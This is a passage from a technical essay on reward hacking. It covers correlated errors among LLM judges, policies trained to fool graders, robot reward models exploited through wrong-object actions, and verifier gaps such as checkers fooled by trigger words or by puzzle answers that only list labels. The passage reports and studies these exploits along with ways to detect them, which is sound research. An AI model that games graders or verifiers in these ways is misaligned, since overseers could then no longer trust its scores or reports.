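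A standard formula turns such overlaps into an effective number of judges. If $n$ judges have an average correlation of $\bar\rho$ between their errors (0 if the errors are unrelated, 1 if they always coincide), then

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\bar\rho}$$

For Kohli's panel, the average correlation $\bar\rho$ was 0.39, so the nine judges provided about as much information as 2.2 independent ones. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be equivalent to no more than 2.6 independent ones. Some of the "errors" may be defensible readings of ambiguous sentences, but on items where at least 80 per cent of people agreed, the nine judges were still equivalent to only 2.7 independent ones.

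In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) compared several panels on pairs of responses where the better one was known. *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of labelling for online shops, reports the same measure for a panel of 21 judge configurations.

| Source | Panel | Average error correlation | Effective judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kohli | 9 judges from 7 families | 0.39 | 2.2 |
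| Hossain and colleagues | 5 small open models, 2 prompts each | 0.21 | 3.5 |
| Hossain and colleagues | GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 0.56 | 1.4 |
| Hossain and colleagues | 6 frontier models and 5 small open ones | 0.19 | 3.8 |
| *SynthAVE* | 21 configurations | 0.36 | 2.6 |

The three frontier models in the third row come from competing companies and were each right 91 to 93 per cent of the time. They still erred together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have.

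The easier ways of making judges differ don't achieve much. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026), expanding a jury from one copy of a small model to five raised accuracy from 46.3 to 48.2 per cent. In Kohli's experiment, rewording the prompt made almost no difference, and asking the judges to reason step by step made their errors slightly more alike. Using a different kind of judge may not be enough either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found correlated errors between language models and decision models, and the language models repeated nearly all of one decision model's confident errors. The study could not determine whether this came from shared training, overly literal reading or unwritten conventions.

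Family matters in some cases. In *SynthAVE*, errors correlated at 0.53 within families and 0.34 across them, and the panel outperformed each of its members. In Kohli's data the difference was small, and the best single judge did about as well as the panel or better. A panel can be worth using, but counting each member as a separate piece of evidence greatly exaggerates how much evidence there is.

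A grader can also share mistakes with the model it grades. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found that judges gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after controlling for accuracy. One large Qwen model judged a small Qwen model to be right 71 per cent of the time and a Llama model 67 per cent of the time, although on the multiple-choice version of the questions the Llama model scored 51 per cent and the small Qwen model 41 per cent. Anyone choosing a second grader therefore has reason to check how much it resembles the policy, as well as how much it resembles the first grader.

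### What a second grader is worth

These correlations can be put into the same terms as the camera example. Suppose two graders each err on a share $p$ of cases, with correlation $\rho$. Given that the first has wrongly approved something, the chance that the second does too is

$$p + \rho(1 - p)$$

For the three frontier judges, $p$ is about 0.08 and $\rho$ is 0.56, which gives 0.60. The table compares such a grader with a hypothetical independent one, and with a small open model that is right 66 per cent of the time and whose errors correlate at only 0.07 with a frontier judge's. The starting odds after the first grader's approval are again 6 to 1. The calculation is rough because it treats picking the worse of two responses as equivalent to approving an exploit.

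| Second grader | Legitimate behaviour passes | Exploit passes | Odds after a pass | Odds after a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier model, if errors were independent | 0.92 | 0.08 | 69 to 1 | about 1 to 2 |
| Frontier model, actual correlation | 0.96 | 0.60 | 9.7 to 1 | about 1 to 2 |
| Small open model | 0.67 | 0.45 | 8.9 to 1 | 3.6 to 1 |

The correlation removes most of the information in a pass, but a failure is as informative as before. When two equally accurate graders usually agree, the designers should take any disagreement between the graders seriously and not be very reassured when they agree.

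The small model makes a worse second grader, even though its errors are nearly unrelated to the frontier model's. It is often wrong, so it rejects a third of the legitimate behaviour and lets through almost half of the exploits. Low correlation helps only if the grader is also reasonably accurate. In experiments by Hossain and colleagues, adding five small models to the six frontier models doubled the effective number of judges but raised the accuracy of the majority vote only from 90 to 91.5 per cent. The three frontier models in the table did better alone, with 93.3 per cent.

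### Exploits that training has found

All of these correlations come from ordinary mistakes on fixed sets of questions. A channel exploit is a mistake that training has selected for because it earns reward, and this could make it either more or less likely to fool another grader.

In *Helping or Herding?* (2023), Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues found that a group of reward models worked better than a single one, and better still when its members were pretrained from different random seeds. They pretrained five language models that differed only in their random seed, fine-tuned each one five times as a reward model, and combined the reward models in groups of five. They then used the reward models to pick the best of many candidate summaries. A larger reward model preferred the chosen summary to the starting model's summary 85.3 per cent of the time for a single reward model, 87.3 per cent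 for a group with the same pretraining and 90 per cent for a group with different pretraining.

Ensembles of reward models did not eliminate reward hacking. A policy trained to be helpful began to write about half of its answers as lists, although only about 8 per cent of the answers in the human preference data were lists. Summaries doubled in length when the policy was trained for quality, and became shorter and omitted numbers when it was trained for factual accuracy. All five members of an ensemble rewarded these habits. Eisenstein and colleagues explain that training can push a policy's outputs far from the reward models' training data, into regions where the models all "erroneously extrapolate in the same manner".

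*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) gives a mathematical version of this result. If the reward models are right on average, a policy trained on their combined score approaches the best possible policy as their number $n$ grows, with a shortfall proportional to $1/\sqrt n$. If they share a bias, it approaches the policy that is best according to that bias. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) reports the same problem with a group of language-model evaluators. The group's reward was smoother than a single evaluator's, but late in training it kept rising while the policy's accuracy in mathematics fell.

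In those experiments, the policy trained against the whole group. A case more relevant to a test is one where a policy trains against one grader and its work is then checked independently. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026), a small Qwen model answered grade-school mathematics problems, judged its own answers without seeing the solutions, and trained on the verdicts. The required answer format left little room for reasoning, which kept its accuracy low. The judge's approval rate rose from 72 to 94 per cent, while the share of correct answers stayed at about 20 per cent.

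Zhou then gave the answers to judges that had not been used in the training. The share of wrong answers accepted by a Llama judge rose from 48 per cent before training to 57 per cent afterwards, and the share accepted by a Gemma judge rose from 76 to 92 per cent. When the Qwen, Llama and Gemma judges all had to agree, they still accepted 55 per cent of the wrong answers. These rates imply that, among answers the Qwen judge had already approved, the panel passed about 66 per cent of the correct ones and 61 per cent of the wrong ones. If the odds that an answer was correct were 6 to 1, passing the panel would therefore raise them to only about 6.5 to 1.

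Much of this weakness comes from judges that are individually easy to fool. If the three had erred independently, they would still have unanimously accepted 47 per cent of the wrong answers. But training had made the answers more convincing to all of them, and Zhou proves that voting can't undo this. If each judge is more likely to accept a wrong answer the more plausible it looks, then so is the panel, under any voting rule where an extra vote in favour never counts against an answer. In an invented example, two judges each accept 90 per cent of plausible wrong answers and 10 per cent of implausible ones. They unanimously accept 41 per cent of wrong answers if half are plausible, and 81 per cent once training has made them all plausible.

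Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, found much less transfer in some cases. The policies were again small Qwen models doing school mathematics, but they trained against separate judges of several sizes. In one example that a 7-billion-parameter judge accepted, the policy correctly worked out that three children had drawn 5, 8 and 28 pictures, then gave the total as 31 instead of 41. After a policy had learned to fool the weakest Qwen judge, its wrong answers were little or no more convincing to a Llama judge than wrong answers had been before training. Exploits found against stronger Qwen judges partly carried over.

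Even so, the Llama judge was a poor check because it had accepted roughly half of the wrong answers at the start. An exploit that had no effect on it would therefore still pass a little under half the time. With Wang's threshold, which let through 80 per cent of correct answers at the start, a pass would raise the odds only from 6 to 1 to about 10 to 1.

The Wang and Zhou studies differ in too many ways to show exactly why their results diverge. One possibility is that a weak judge accepts answers that nobody else would, while only answers that would look right to almost anyone fool a strong judge. The errors that Wang examined don't clearly support this, since arithmetic slips were about equally common whichever judge the policy had trained against. Larger judges held up better within each family. After training, the smallest Qwen judge accepted 99 per cent of one policy's wrong answers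 and the largest accepted 47 per cent. But an OLMo judge of the same size as the largest Qwen accepted 89 per cent, so size alone is a poor guide when choosing a replacement judge.

### The same grader with a different procedure

The most effective change in Zhou's experiments kept the same grader model but altered how it worked. The grader accepted 71.9 per cent of wrong answers when it was told to redo the calculation, but 1.2 per cent when it had to commit to its own answer before using the proposed one. It could see the proposed answer in both cases.

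This works because the proposed answer no longer influences the judge's own solution. A judge that solves the problem independently and accepts only an exact match will approve a wrong answer only when it makes the same mistake. So its rate of false approvals can't be higher than its own error rate on those problems, which was about 7 per cent here. Zhou also uses this limit to check the judge. If a judge is supposed to solve problems independently but approves wrong answers more often than it gets such problems wrong, the proposed answers must be influencing it.

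The guarantee depends on whether the judge can do the task and whether the task has an answer that two solvers can compare. A judge that solves only 30 per cent of the problems could approve up to 70 per cent of the wrong answers. An exploit would then be as likely to survive as it was with the second camera right beside the first.

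## Robot experiments with learned success detectors

A simulator records the position of every object at every moment, including positions that the reward channel never receives, so a robotics team can compare a behaviour's score with what actually happened. Several groups did this in 2026 for vision-language models, which are becoming common as graders in robotics. These models take camera images and a written instruction and estimate how well the robot has carried out the instruction.

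### How a visual reward model scores a robot

Until recently, a team training a robot on a new task had two main ways to get a reward. People could label each attempt by hand, which required someone's time throughout training. Alternatively, an engineer could write a formula for the task, like the one that rewarded the height of a brick's bottom face, and correct it by trial and error. Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026) call such formulas brittle in *RoboReward*. With a visual reward model, the team only has to describe the new task in a sentence.

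Their model, also called RoboReward, takes a video of a whole attempt and the instruction, and scores the attempt from 1 (nothing relevant to the goal has changed) to 5 (every requirement is met). Most robot recordings show successes, so the team made examples of failure by changing a video's instruction. A video of a robot putting a pepper in a pot, for example, could become a failed attempt at cleaning the pot. They also cut successful videos short.

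The scores were good enough to train a real robot arm. Its success rate rose from 5 to 50 per cent at moving a toy monkey onto a towel, and from 10 to 80 per cent at opening a drawer. When a person gave the reward instead, the rates reached 75 and 90 per cent.

Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026), in *Robometer*, trained a second model of this kind on more than a million recordings from 21 types of robot, including many failed attempts. Robometer takes a few frames and estimates, at each one, how far the task has progressed and how likely it is to be complete. Its training included videos paired with the instruction for a different task, and the correct progress for these videos was zero.

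In both cases the reward channel consists of the camera, the choice of frames, the instruction and the model, and a team can carry all of it over from a simulator to a real robot.

### High scores for the wrong object

Liang and colleagues compared the two models, RoboReward and Robometer, on a real robot arm that had to take a bowl out of a dish rack and put it on a cluttered table. RoboReward often gave the maximum score when the arm moved some other object. That score also ended the attempt and counted it as a success, so training reinforced the mistake. During training, 45 of RoboReward's 51 positive verdicts were false, while all 18 of Robometer's were correct. The arm's success rate rose from 20 to 55 per cent with RoboReward and to 85 per cent with Robometer.

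A second task was to put a toy corn cob in a pot and then put the lid on. RoboReward often gave the maximum score when the corn landed near the pot, and the policy trained on those scores ended up dropping corn in various parts of the dish rack. Its success rate stayed at 20 per cent, compared with 70 per cent for the policy trained with Robometer.

Schroeder, Weng and colleagues (2026), in *SOLE-R1*, looked for this problem across 40 tasks, with robots that started from random movements. For each task, they compared the highest progress the reward model predicted with the highest true reward the robot achieved. Training with general-purpose models such as GPT-5 failed mainly because predicted progress was high while true reward was low. The models missed brief events, misjudged objects partly out of view, and gave moderate scores to scenes that only looked nearly finished. The team's own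 reward model, SOLE-R1, was less prone to this problem, but a version trained only on expert recordings was much easier to exploit. *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2026) reports an extreme case in a simulated assembly task, where the predicted reward rose during training although the policy never completed the task.

A team that occasionally checks the true success rate would catch a case like that quickly. An exploit is harder to notice when the robot is also getting better at the task.

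### Success and failure rising together

Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *CriticHack*, found such a case. They told a simulated arm to open the middle drawer of a cabinet whose upper drawer was already partly open. An attempt succeeded if the middle drawer ended at least 54 millimetres open. A failed attempt counted as a wrong-object failure if the arm pulled the upper drawer out more than 20 millimetres further. In most of the other failures, the arm achieved very little. The team labelled the attempts using the simulator's record of the joints, while Robometer received only eight camera frames and the instruction.

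The starting policy, trained on demonstrations, succeeded in 17.2 per cent of attempts and opened the wrong drawer in 14.1 per cent. The team trained copies of it with Robometer's final success probability as the reward. As a control, they trained other copies on the simulator's measure of how far the middle drawer had opened. Both groups used the same training method and 5,040 attempts per run, so any difference in the results had to come from the reward.

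| Reward used in training | Change in success (percentage points) | Change in wrong-object failures (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Robometer | +10.2 | +10.9 |
| RoboReward, larger version | +5.9 | +11.6 |
| True completion (control) | +13.9 | +1.6 |

Both figures rose in all five Robometer runs. Robometer increased wrong-object failures by 9.2 points relative to the control, with a 95 per cent interval from about 5 to 13. Three more runs of each kind gave a similar result. The effect was smaller on a second drawer layout with a different starting policy, where wrong-object failures rose by 3.8 points under Robometer and fell by 1.6 under a version of the true reward.

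While the success rate rose from 17 to 27 per cent, the policy became almost as likely to open the wrong drawer as the right one. Anyone who followed only the success rate would have had little reason to worry.

The team then moved the policies to a real Franka arm without further training. They matched the simulation's cabinet scale and camera placement, so this is a clean example of the invariance test. Over 120 trials each, the starting policy opened the wrong drawer 8.3 per cent of the time, the Robometer policies 24.2 per cent and the control policies 10.0 per cent. Success rates, in the same order, were 10.8, 17.5 and 20.0 per cent. The plausible range for the 14.2-point gap in wrong-drawer rates between the Robometer and control policies is 4 to 25 points, but each of the three Robometer policies opened the wrong drawer more often than any control policy did.

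So the exploit survived the move to a real robot. Its score survived too. Luo and colleagues ran Robometer on the videos of the starting policy's real trials, and the averages can be set beside those from the simulator:

| Outcome | Mean score in the simulator | Mean score on the real robot |
|---|---|---|
| Middle drawer opened | 0.64 | 0.34 |
| Wrong drawer opened | 0.61 | 0.59 |
| All attempts | 0.32 | 0.10 |

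The legitimate behaviour lost nearly half its score in the move, while the exploit lost almost none. A designer who cleared any behaviour that kept its score would have cleared the exploit, which used the wrong drawer, and suspected the legitimate behaviour. The real averages rest on only 13 successes and 10 wrong-object failures, so the size of the difference is uncertain, but nothing in these scores would have counted against the exploit.

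### Why training increases both outcomes

A simple model of training explains the pattern. Suppose that training looks for a policy $\pi$ with a high expected score $r$, but penalises it for departing from the starting policy $\pi_0$:

$$\mathbb E_\pi[r] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0)$$

The KL divergence measures how far the new policy's behaviour is from the old, and $\beta$ sets the size of the penalty. If $\tau$ stands for one complete attempt, the best policy for this objective is

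$$\pi_\beta(\tau) \propto \pi_0(\tau)\, e^{r(\tau)/\beta}$$

Training multiplies the probability of each attempt by the exponential of its score, then rescales the probabilities so that they add up to 1. Attempts that the starting policy already made become more or less common according to their scores.

When the penalty is large, so that the policy changes only a little, an outcome $c$ that starts with a share $p_0(c)$ of all attempts ends with a share of about

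$$p_0(c)\left(1 + \frac{\bar r_c - \bar r}{\beta}\right)$$

Here $\bar r_c$ is the outcome's average score under the starting policy and $\bar r$ is the average score over all attempts. An outcome therefore becomes more common if it scores above the average of the attempts it can replace, even if it doesn't score above a success.

The rough calculation below uses the drawer figures to show how this works. It gives every attempt the average score for its outcome, sets $1/\beta$ to 2, and derives the score for other failures from the overall average of 0.32.

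| Outcome | Starting share | Mean score | Multiplier $e^{2r}$ | New share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 17% | 0.64 | 3.6 | 30% |
| Wrong drawer | 14% | 0.61 | 3.4 | 23% |
| Other failure | 69% | 0.18 | 1.4 | 47% |

The real runs ended at about 27 per cent success and 25 per cent wrong-object failures. Luo and colleagues reweighted 512 individual attempts, each by its own score, and predicted rises of 9.7 percentage points in success and 7.2 in wrong-object failures. The actual rises averaged 10.0 and 10.2 points over all eight Robometer runs. An exact match was unlikely, because real training also produces behaviour that the starting policy never showed.

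The additional successes and wrong-object failures mostly replaced other failures, in which the attempt achieved little. On the second drawer layout, the team compared attempts from the same starting conditions before and after training. Across five runs, 302 of the other failures became successes and 189 became wrong-object failures. Only 45 successes became wrong-object failures.

### Why the reward model looked accurate

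Before training with a reward model, a team would normally check how well the model separates successes from failures. A common measure is the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen success scores higher than a randomly chosen failure. A value of 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than chance. Robometer's AUROC on the starting policy's attempts was 0.850, which looks respectable.

This figure averages over two very different comparisons. If $S$, $W$ and $N$ stand for successes, wrong-object failures and other failures, and $\lambda$ is the fraction of failures that involve the wrong object, then

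$$A_{\text{overall}} = \lambda A_{S,W} + (1-\lambda) A_{S,N}$$

Of the 424 failures, 72 were wrong-object failures, so $\lambda$ was 0.17. Robometer separated successes from the other failures well, at 0.914, but was close to chance on wrong-object failures, at 0.539. The weighted average is $0.17 \times 0.539 + 0.83 \times 0.914 = 0.850$. It is close to the higher score because the other, easier failures were about five times as numerous.

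This qualifies a finding by Lee and colleagues. In their simulated tasks, more accurate reward models led to more successful policies, with a correlation of 0.83, and they concluded that accuracy on stored recordings is a good guide to how training will turn out. That may well be true of the success rate, but the success rate doesn't show whether the robot failed the remaining attempts by fumbling harmlessly or by pulling the wrong drawer without hesitation.

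Measuring the AUROC on wrong-object failures alone is not enough either. Luo and colleagues ran a set of smaller experiments in which the policy could only choose among 24 fixed patterns of random noise, each of which made the robot behave somewhat differently. In the drawer experiments with Robometer, the change in wrong-object failures had a correlation of 0.10 with that AUROC and 0.80 with the gap between the average wrong-object score and the overall average.

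In these smaller experiments, stronger training also let the policy concentrate on the few highest-scoring patterns instead of benefiting from everything above average, so the result depended on which outcome had the very highest scores. In one run, wrong-object failures rose from 8 to 54 out of 64 while successes fell from 12 to 4, a change that would be hard to miss. The exploit is hardest to notice under milder training, when successes are still increasing.

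Wrong-object failures clearly increased in only 11 of the 20 small runs. They increased in all five drawer runs with Robometer, but in none of the six with LIV, an older model that measures how well an image matches a sentence.

### Rearranging the cubes

In the second task, the arm had to place a bright red cube on a wooden block, with a decoy cube nearby. Stacking the decoy counted as a wrong-object failure. The starting policy mostly chose a cube by its position, so swapping the two cubes usually changed which one it stacked.

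Robometer's scores also depended on position. When the decoy was nearly the same red as the target, the average scores for completed stacks were as follows:

| Cube that the arm stacked | Taken from the first position | Taken from the second position |
|---|---|---|
| Red target | 0.55 | 0.73 |
| Near-red decoy | 0.52 | 0.67 |

Taking a cube from the second position added at least 0.15 to the score, while taking the correct cube added at most 0.06. Since the policy was choosing between positions, a decoy stack mainly replaced a target stack. The team therefore compared decoy stacks with target stacks to predict the result of training in three arrangements.

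With the target in the first position, the decoy scored 0.67 and the target 0.55, so they predicted that training would favour the decoy. Wrong-object stacks rose from 20 to 69 per cent. With the cubes swapped, the target scored 0.73 and the decoy 0.52, and wrong-object stacks fell from 18 per cent to zero. In the third arrangement, the target was back in the first position, but the decoy was sometimes near-red and sometimes blue. Robometer gave blue stacks very low scores. The policy chose the same position for both colours, and the target's position now scored higher on average. Wrong-object stacks again fell from 18 per cent to zero. Success exceeded 80 per cent in both arrangements where the exploit disappeared.

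This result qualifies the case against changing the environment. The reward model had the same weakness throughout, but whether training exploited it depended on the position of two cubes. A team that trained in several arrangements and looked at the outcomes would have found the problem. Moving the cubes changes the environment, but it also changes the image that the reward model scores.

However, two of the three arrangements would have made Robometer look excellent, and anyone without the score table would not know which to try. The team also trained new policies for each arrangement rather than testing a finished one. Suppose a policy from the first arrangement has learned to take whatever is in the second position. If a designer swaps the cubes, it will stack the red one, and its average score should rise from about 0.67 to 0.73. The invariance test would then clear a policy that chooses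 cubes by position, regardless of which one it is supposed to pick up. To catch this, the designer would have to notice that the policy took a different cube before the swap.

Luo and colleagues turned their rule into a check that a team can run before training. The team records a few hundred attempts by the starting policy, labels the outcomes, and checks whether the suspected failure scores above the attempts it could replace. The prediction was right in all nine of their main studies, and they made seven of those predictions before training began. If there is no simulator, a person can label the outcomes from video. But someone has to think of the failure first, because the score of an exploit without its own label is averaged with those of other attempts.

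### Putting the other objects back

The wrong-drawer exploit gets its score by moving an object that the instruction doesn't mention. Luo and colleagues therefore changed the frames given to Robometer. After each attempt, they restored the simulator to its state at each frame, put every unnamed object back where it had started, and rendered the frame again. The robot and the named objects stayed where they were. The same Robometer then scored the new frames with the same instruction.

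This channel perturbation changes the sensor's input. In the starting policies' attempts, legitimate behaviour kept nearly all of its score and the exploits lost most of theirs:

| Attempt | Score on original frames | Score with unnamed objects put back |
|---|---|---|
| Middle drawer opened | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| Wrong drawer opened | 0.61 | 0.19 |
| Red target stacked | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| Near-red decoy stacked | 0.67 | 0.01 |

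A wrong-drawer attempt now scored below the overall average of 0.27, so the rule predicted that training on the new scores would not favour it. In three runs, success rose by 14.1 points and wrong-object failures by 1.9, almost the same as in the control trained on true completion. On the real arm, the new policies opened the wrong drawer in 10.8 per cent of trials, compared with 24.2 per cent for the original Robometer policies. Both sets of policies succeeded about equally often. In the stacking arrangement that had gone badly, wrong-object stacks disappeared and success rose from 19 to 82 per cent.

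Redrawing the frames might itself have changed the scores, so the team also redrew them without putting anything back, and the exploit returned. Three stacking runs ended with 47 to 91 decoy stacks in 128 attempts, and wrong-object failures in the drawer task rose from 72 to 133 out of 512.

They also tried a simpler rule, which gave no reward if any unnamed object had moved by more than a millimetre. It failed on the drawer task because 85 of the starting policy's 88 successes had nudged another drawer by at least that much. Training on the rule reduced the successes to 25 out of 512. The rule would also have been nearly useless as a test, since almost every legitimate attempt would have failed it. Putting the objects back works better because it removes the credit for moving them without penalising accidental bumps.

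The method is limited by its need for a simulator during training, although the finished policy can run on a real robot. A team that trains directly on hardware can't put a drawer back in a recorded video unless it can edit the images convincingly.

It also requires the team to know which objects matter. This is easy for "Open the middle drawer", but an instruction to clear the table names no specific object, and a robot may have to move a box to reach the cup behind it. Finally, the change exposes only exploits that involve the unnamed objects. It would not expose a robot that hovers its hand in front of the object it was told to grasp, because there would be nothing to put back.

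### Changing the instruction or the grader

It is easier to keep the recorded frames and change only the instruction. Luo and colleagues rescored 3,584 drawer attempts this way. With the instruction "pick up the cup", every type of attempt scored close to zero, so Robometer could at least distinguish opening a drawer from lifting a cup. With "open the top drawer", attempts that had opened the middle drawer averaged 0.75, while those that had opened the top drawer, which should have scored highest, averaged 0.60.

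This test needs no simulator and no new attempts, and it shows that Robometer responds to the kind of task but not to which drawer the instruction names. Robometer's training included videos paired with the wrong task, but evidently too few in which a robot performed the right action on the wrong object in the same scene. Luo and colleagues recommend adding such examples.

The test doesn't provide a fix, though. Subtracting the score for the top drawer from the score for the middle drawer gave a result that ranked successes above wrong-object failures only 19 per cent of the time.

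Rewording an instruction is more likely to give a misleading test result than naming a different object. *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (2026) reports that vision-language reward models can give contradictory rewards to the same recording when somebody paraphrases the instruction. If this often happens to legitimate behaviour, a lost score is as weak a sign of exploitation as it was with the badly lit camera.

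Replacing Robometer with RoboReward would not have caught the wrong-drawer error. On the starting policy's attempts, RoboReward gave successes and wrong-object failures the same average score, 0.95 on a scale from 0 to 1. It also failed the test with the changed instruction. Both models are fine-tuned versions of Qwen3-VL, and both were trained on the Open X-Embodiment and RoboArena collections of robot recordings. This overlap may explain the shared fault, but nobody has tested that.

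But on the bowl task, Robometer had rejected the mistakes that RoboReward accepted. A second success detector can therefore reliably catch one wrong-object exploit but fail to catch another that sounds almost the same.

A grader with outside information did better. On the second drawer layout, Luo and colleagues trained a small classifier on 384 attempts that the simulator had labelled as successes or failures. The classifier used the policy's two cameras instead of the reward camera. Over six runs with this classifier as the reward, success rose by 15.8 points and wrong-object failures did not increase. Multiplying its output by Robometer's score made practically no difference. However, this method needs true labels for each new task, which a general reward model was supposed to make unnecessary.

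### Which sensors reveal a false success

Another way to change the channel is to add a different kind of sensor. Bedi (2026), in *How Visible Are Silent Manipulation Failures?*, tested how much this could help catch failures that a robot's own success check had approved. In simulation, two arms either passed a cube between them or inserted a peg into a socket. Bedi varied the objects' positions and friction so that some attempts failed naturally, and kept 500 approved attempts at each task. The check used only data from the arms and was so loose that 48 per cent of the approved cube transfers and 32 per cent of the insertions had failed, according to the simulator's record.

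Bedi then trained two detectors to find these false positives. One used the speeds of the arm joints, and the other used the position and apparent size of the object in the final camera image.

| Task | False positives found from joint speeds | False positives found from the camera image |
|---|---|---|
| Cube transfer | 97% | 99% |
| Peg insertion | 65% | 94% |

In the cube task, the original check and the joint detector both used data from the arms, so most of the mistakes came from the rule rather than a lack of information, and a better rule could correct them. Joint data were less informative in the peg task, because an arm can move in much the same way whether or not the peg has gone in, so a camera added information that the joint data lacked.

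Even these figures for the joints are probably too high. The simulator had no sensor noise, and the detector relied on speed differences of about one part in a thousand, which a real robot's sensors would probably not detect. The scripted controller also steered towards the peg's true position, so its movements contained clues that a learned policy's might not. Bedi describes the results as an optimistic upper bound. The study covered only two tasks, with a single random seed.

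Bedi's conclusion that a team generally needs a camera to catch such failures applies to robots whose success check relies on the arm. But Robometer already had a camera, and the images showed clearly enough which drawer was open. For that exploit, joint angles might be the better check, because the arm has to reach higher to pull the upper drawer than the middle one. Liang and colleagues note that Robometer has no direct information about contact forces or grasp stability, so a touch sensor could help with failures that don't show on camera. It would not help with the drawers, since both have handles and the arm does pull one of them.

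## Language-model experiments with automated verifiers

When a language model is learning mathematics or programming, a verifier usually scores its answers. Because the verifier is software, researchers can alter it and score the same answer again within seconds. This makes channel perturbations much easier than in robotics, where they can involve blocking a camera.

### One verifier for thousands of tasks

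The name "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards" comes from the training recipe for a model called Tülu 3, and the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 made the method popular. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies, describe how it usually works. The model writes a group of $G$ answers to the same task. The verifier compares each one with a reference answer, or runs it against a set of tests if it is a program, and returns a reward $r_i$ of 1 or 0. An algorithm called GRPO then compares each answer with the rest of its group:

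$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{s}$$

Here $\bar r$ is the group's average reward and $s$ is the standard deviation of its rewards. Training makes answers with a positive $A_i$ more likely and answers with a negative $A_i$ less likely. If one answer out of eight passes, it gets about +2.6 and the others get about −0.4 each. $A_i$ does not depend on why an answer passed. If all eight answers to a hard task are wrong but the verifier passes one, that false positive also gets about +2.6.

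In this reward channel, each task has its own reference answer or tests, but thousands of tasks share the code that reads and compares the answers, so a gap in that code is present in all of them. Gupta and Joshi mention a mathematics checker that accepts answers that are off by one whenever the reference is 10,000 or larger. Some language models used as verifiers approve a response consisting of a single colon. Giving the trained model new problems would not expose either gap.

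Errors that a model can learn to trigger do far more harm than random ones. In a study covered by the survey, researchers flipped the rewards for 40 per cent of the questions, and a Qwen model still rose from 5 to 72 per cent on a mathematics test, compared with 76 per cent when the rewards were correct. A Llama model did much worse, collapsing at 30 per cent. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, planted systematic errors in a checker for arithmetic tasks. Gupta and Joshi report that a model trained with the sound checker got 85.6 per cent of answers right. When the checker also rewarded wrong answers containing the word "python", accuracy was 0.6 per cent. When it rewarded wrong answers that opened with "Certainly", accuracy levelled off at 64.3 per cent. The model did not exploit a trigger that worked only half the time.

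Using a trusted verifier to score every tenth step was enough to reduce a plateau to a delay. The trusted verifier had to score every second step to prevent a collapse, and even then the model kept producing the trigger.

### A rule about trains and a list of names

Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, studied a gap in a verifier for logic puzzles. Each puzzle describes some trains and their cars, states which trains go east and which go west, and asks for a short rule that explains the difference. In their simplest example, train0 has a red car and goes east, and train1 has a blue car and goes west. Both of these answers pass:

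| Answer | In words | In the puzzle's notation |
|---|---|---|
| Genuine rule | A train is eastbound if it carries a red car | `eastbound(T) :- has_car(T,C), car_color(C,red).` |
| List of labels | Train0 is eastbound and train1 is westbound | `eastbound(train0). westbound(train1).` |

The verifier checks only whether the answer labels the trains in the puzzle correctly. This is sensible because a rule can be written in many equivalent ways, and comparing its text with a reference solution would reject correct answers. But the list also labels every train correctly, although it contains no rule and could not label a third train.

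Some of the lists looked like rules. One GPT-5 answer had the form "a train is eastbound if it has car0_1, or ..., or car10_1". This is still a list because it names each car individually, but someone skimming the answers could easily miss that.

### Renaming the objects

To detect such answers, Helff and colleagues use a method called isomorphic perturbation testing:

1. The model gives one answer to a puzzle.
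2. The verifier scores the answer on the original puzzle.
3. A program gives every train and car a new name, but leaves their colours and other attributes alone. Train0 might become t1, for example, and it still has a red car.
4. The verifier scores the same answer on the renamed puzzle.

The red-car rule passes both times, but the list fails the second time because no train is called train0 any more. An answer that passes step 2 but fails step 4 counts as a shortcut.

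The team tried this on 1,000 puzzles at 20 levels of difficulty. The shortcuts were distributed as follows:

| Model | Trained on verifiable rewards | Shortcuts, levels 1–10 | Shortcuts, levels 11–20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Nano | Presumably | 37 | 331 |
| GPT-5 Mini, high effort | Presumably | 1 | 82 |
| GPT-5 Mini, medium effort | Presumably | 0 | 32 |
| GPT-5 Mini, low effort | Presumably | 0 | 0 |
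| GPT-5 | Presumably | 0 | 4 |
| OLMo-3.1 32B | Yes | 3 | 10 |
| OLMo-3 (two sizes) | Yes | 0 | 0 |
| Eight other models | No, or presumably not | 0 | 0 |

Helff and colleagues report in their text 40 shortcuts on the ten easier levels and 458 on the ten harder ones, and say that GPT-5 Mini's count rose from 0 to 32 to 84 as its reasoning effort increased. Their table differs from these totals by one in places. GPT-5 Nano accounts for nearly three quarters of all the shortcuts, but the other models together also took more on the harder levels (128) than on the easier ones (4). A model that can't find the rule still gets a reward for a list, so it makes sense that lists become more common as the puzzles get harder.

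The other patterns are less certain. The team's *Reward Hacking & SLR-Bench Leaderboard*, which covers many more models, shows that more reasoning doesn't always lead to more shortcuts. GPT-5 Nano took 70 shortcuts at low reasoning effort, 368 at medium and 325 at high, and the open model GPT-OSS 120B took 4, 57 and 11. Not every model that reasons at length takes shortcuts. OpenAI's o3 Mini took 140, but GPT-5.4 Mini and Gemini 3 Flash took none, and Gemini 3 Flash found a genuine rule for 81 per cent of the puzzles.

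No model that Helff and colleagues classed as trained without verifiable rewards took a shortcut. But the researchers had to presume how OpenAI had trained its models, and the two OLMo-3 models also took no shortcuts, despite training on verifiable rewards. OLMo-3.1, which had the same kind of training for longer, took 13. That is consistent with models learning to take shortcuts as training continues, but comparing finished models can't establish the cause.

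### Training with two different verifiers

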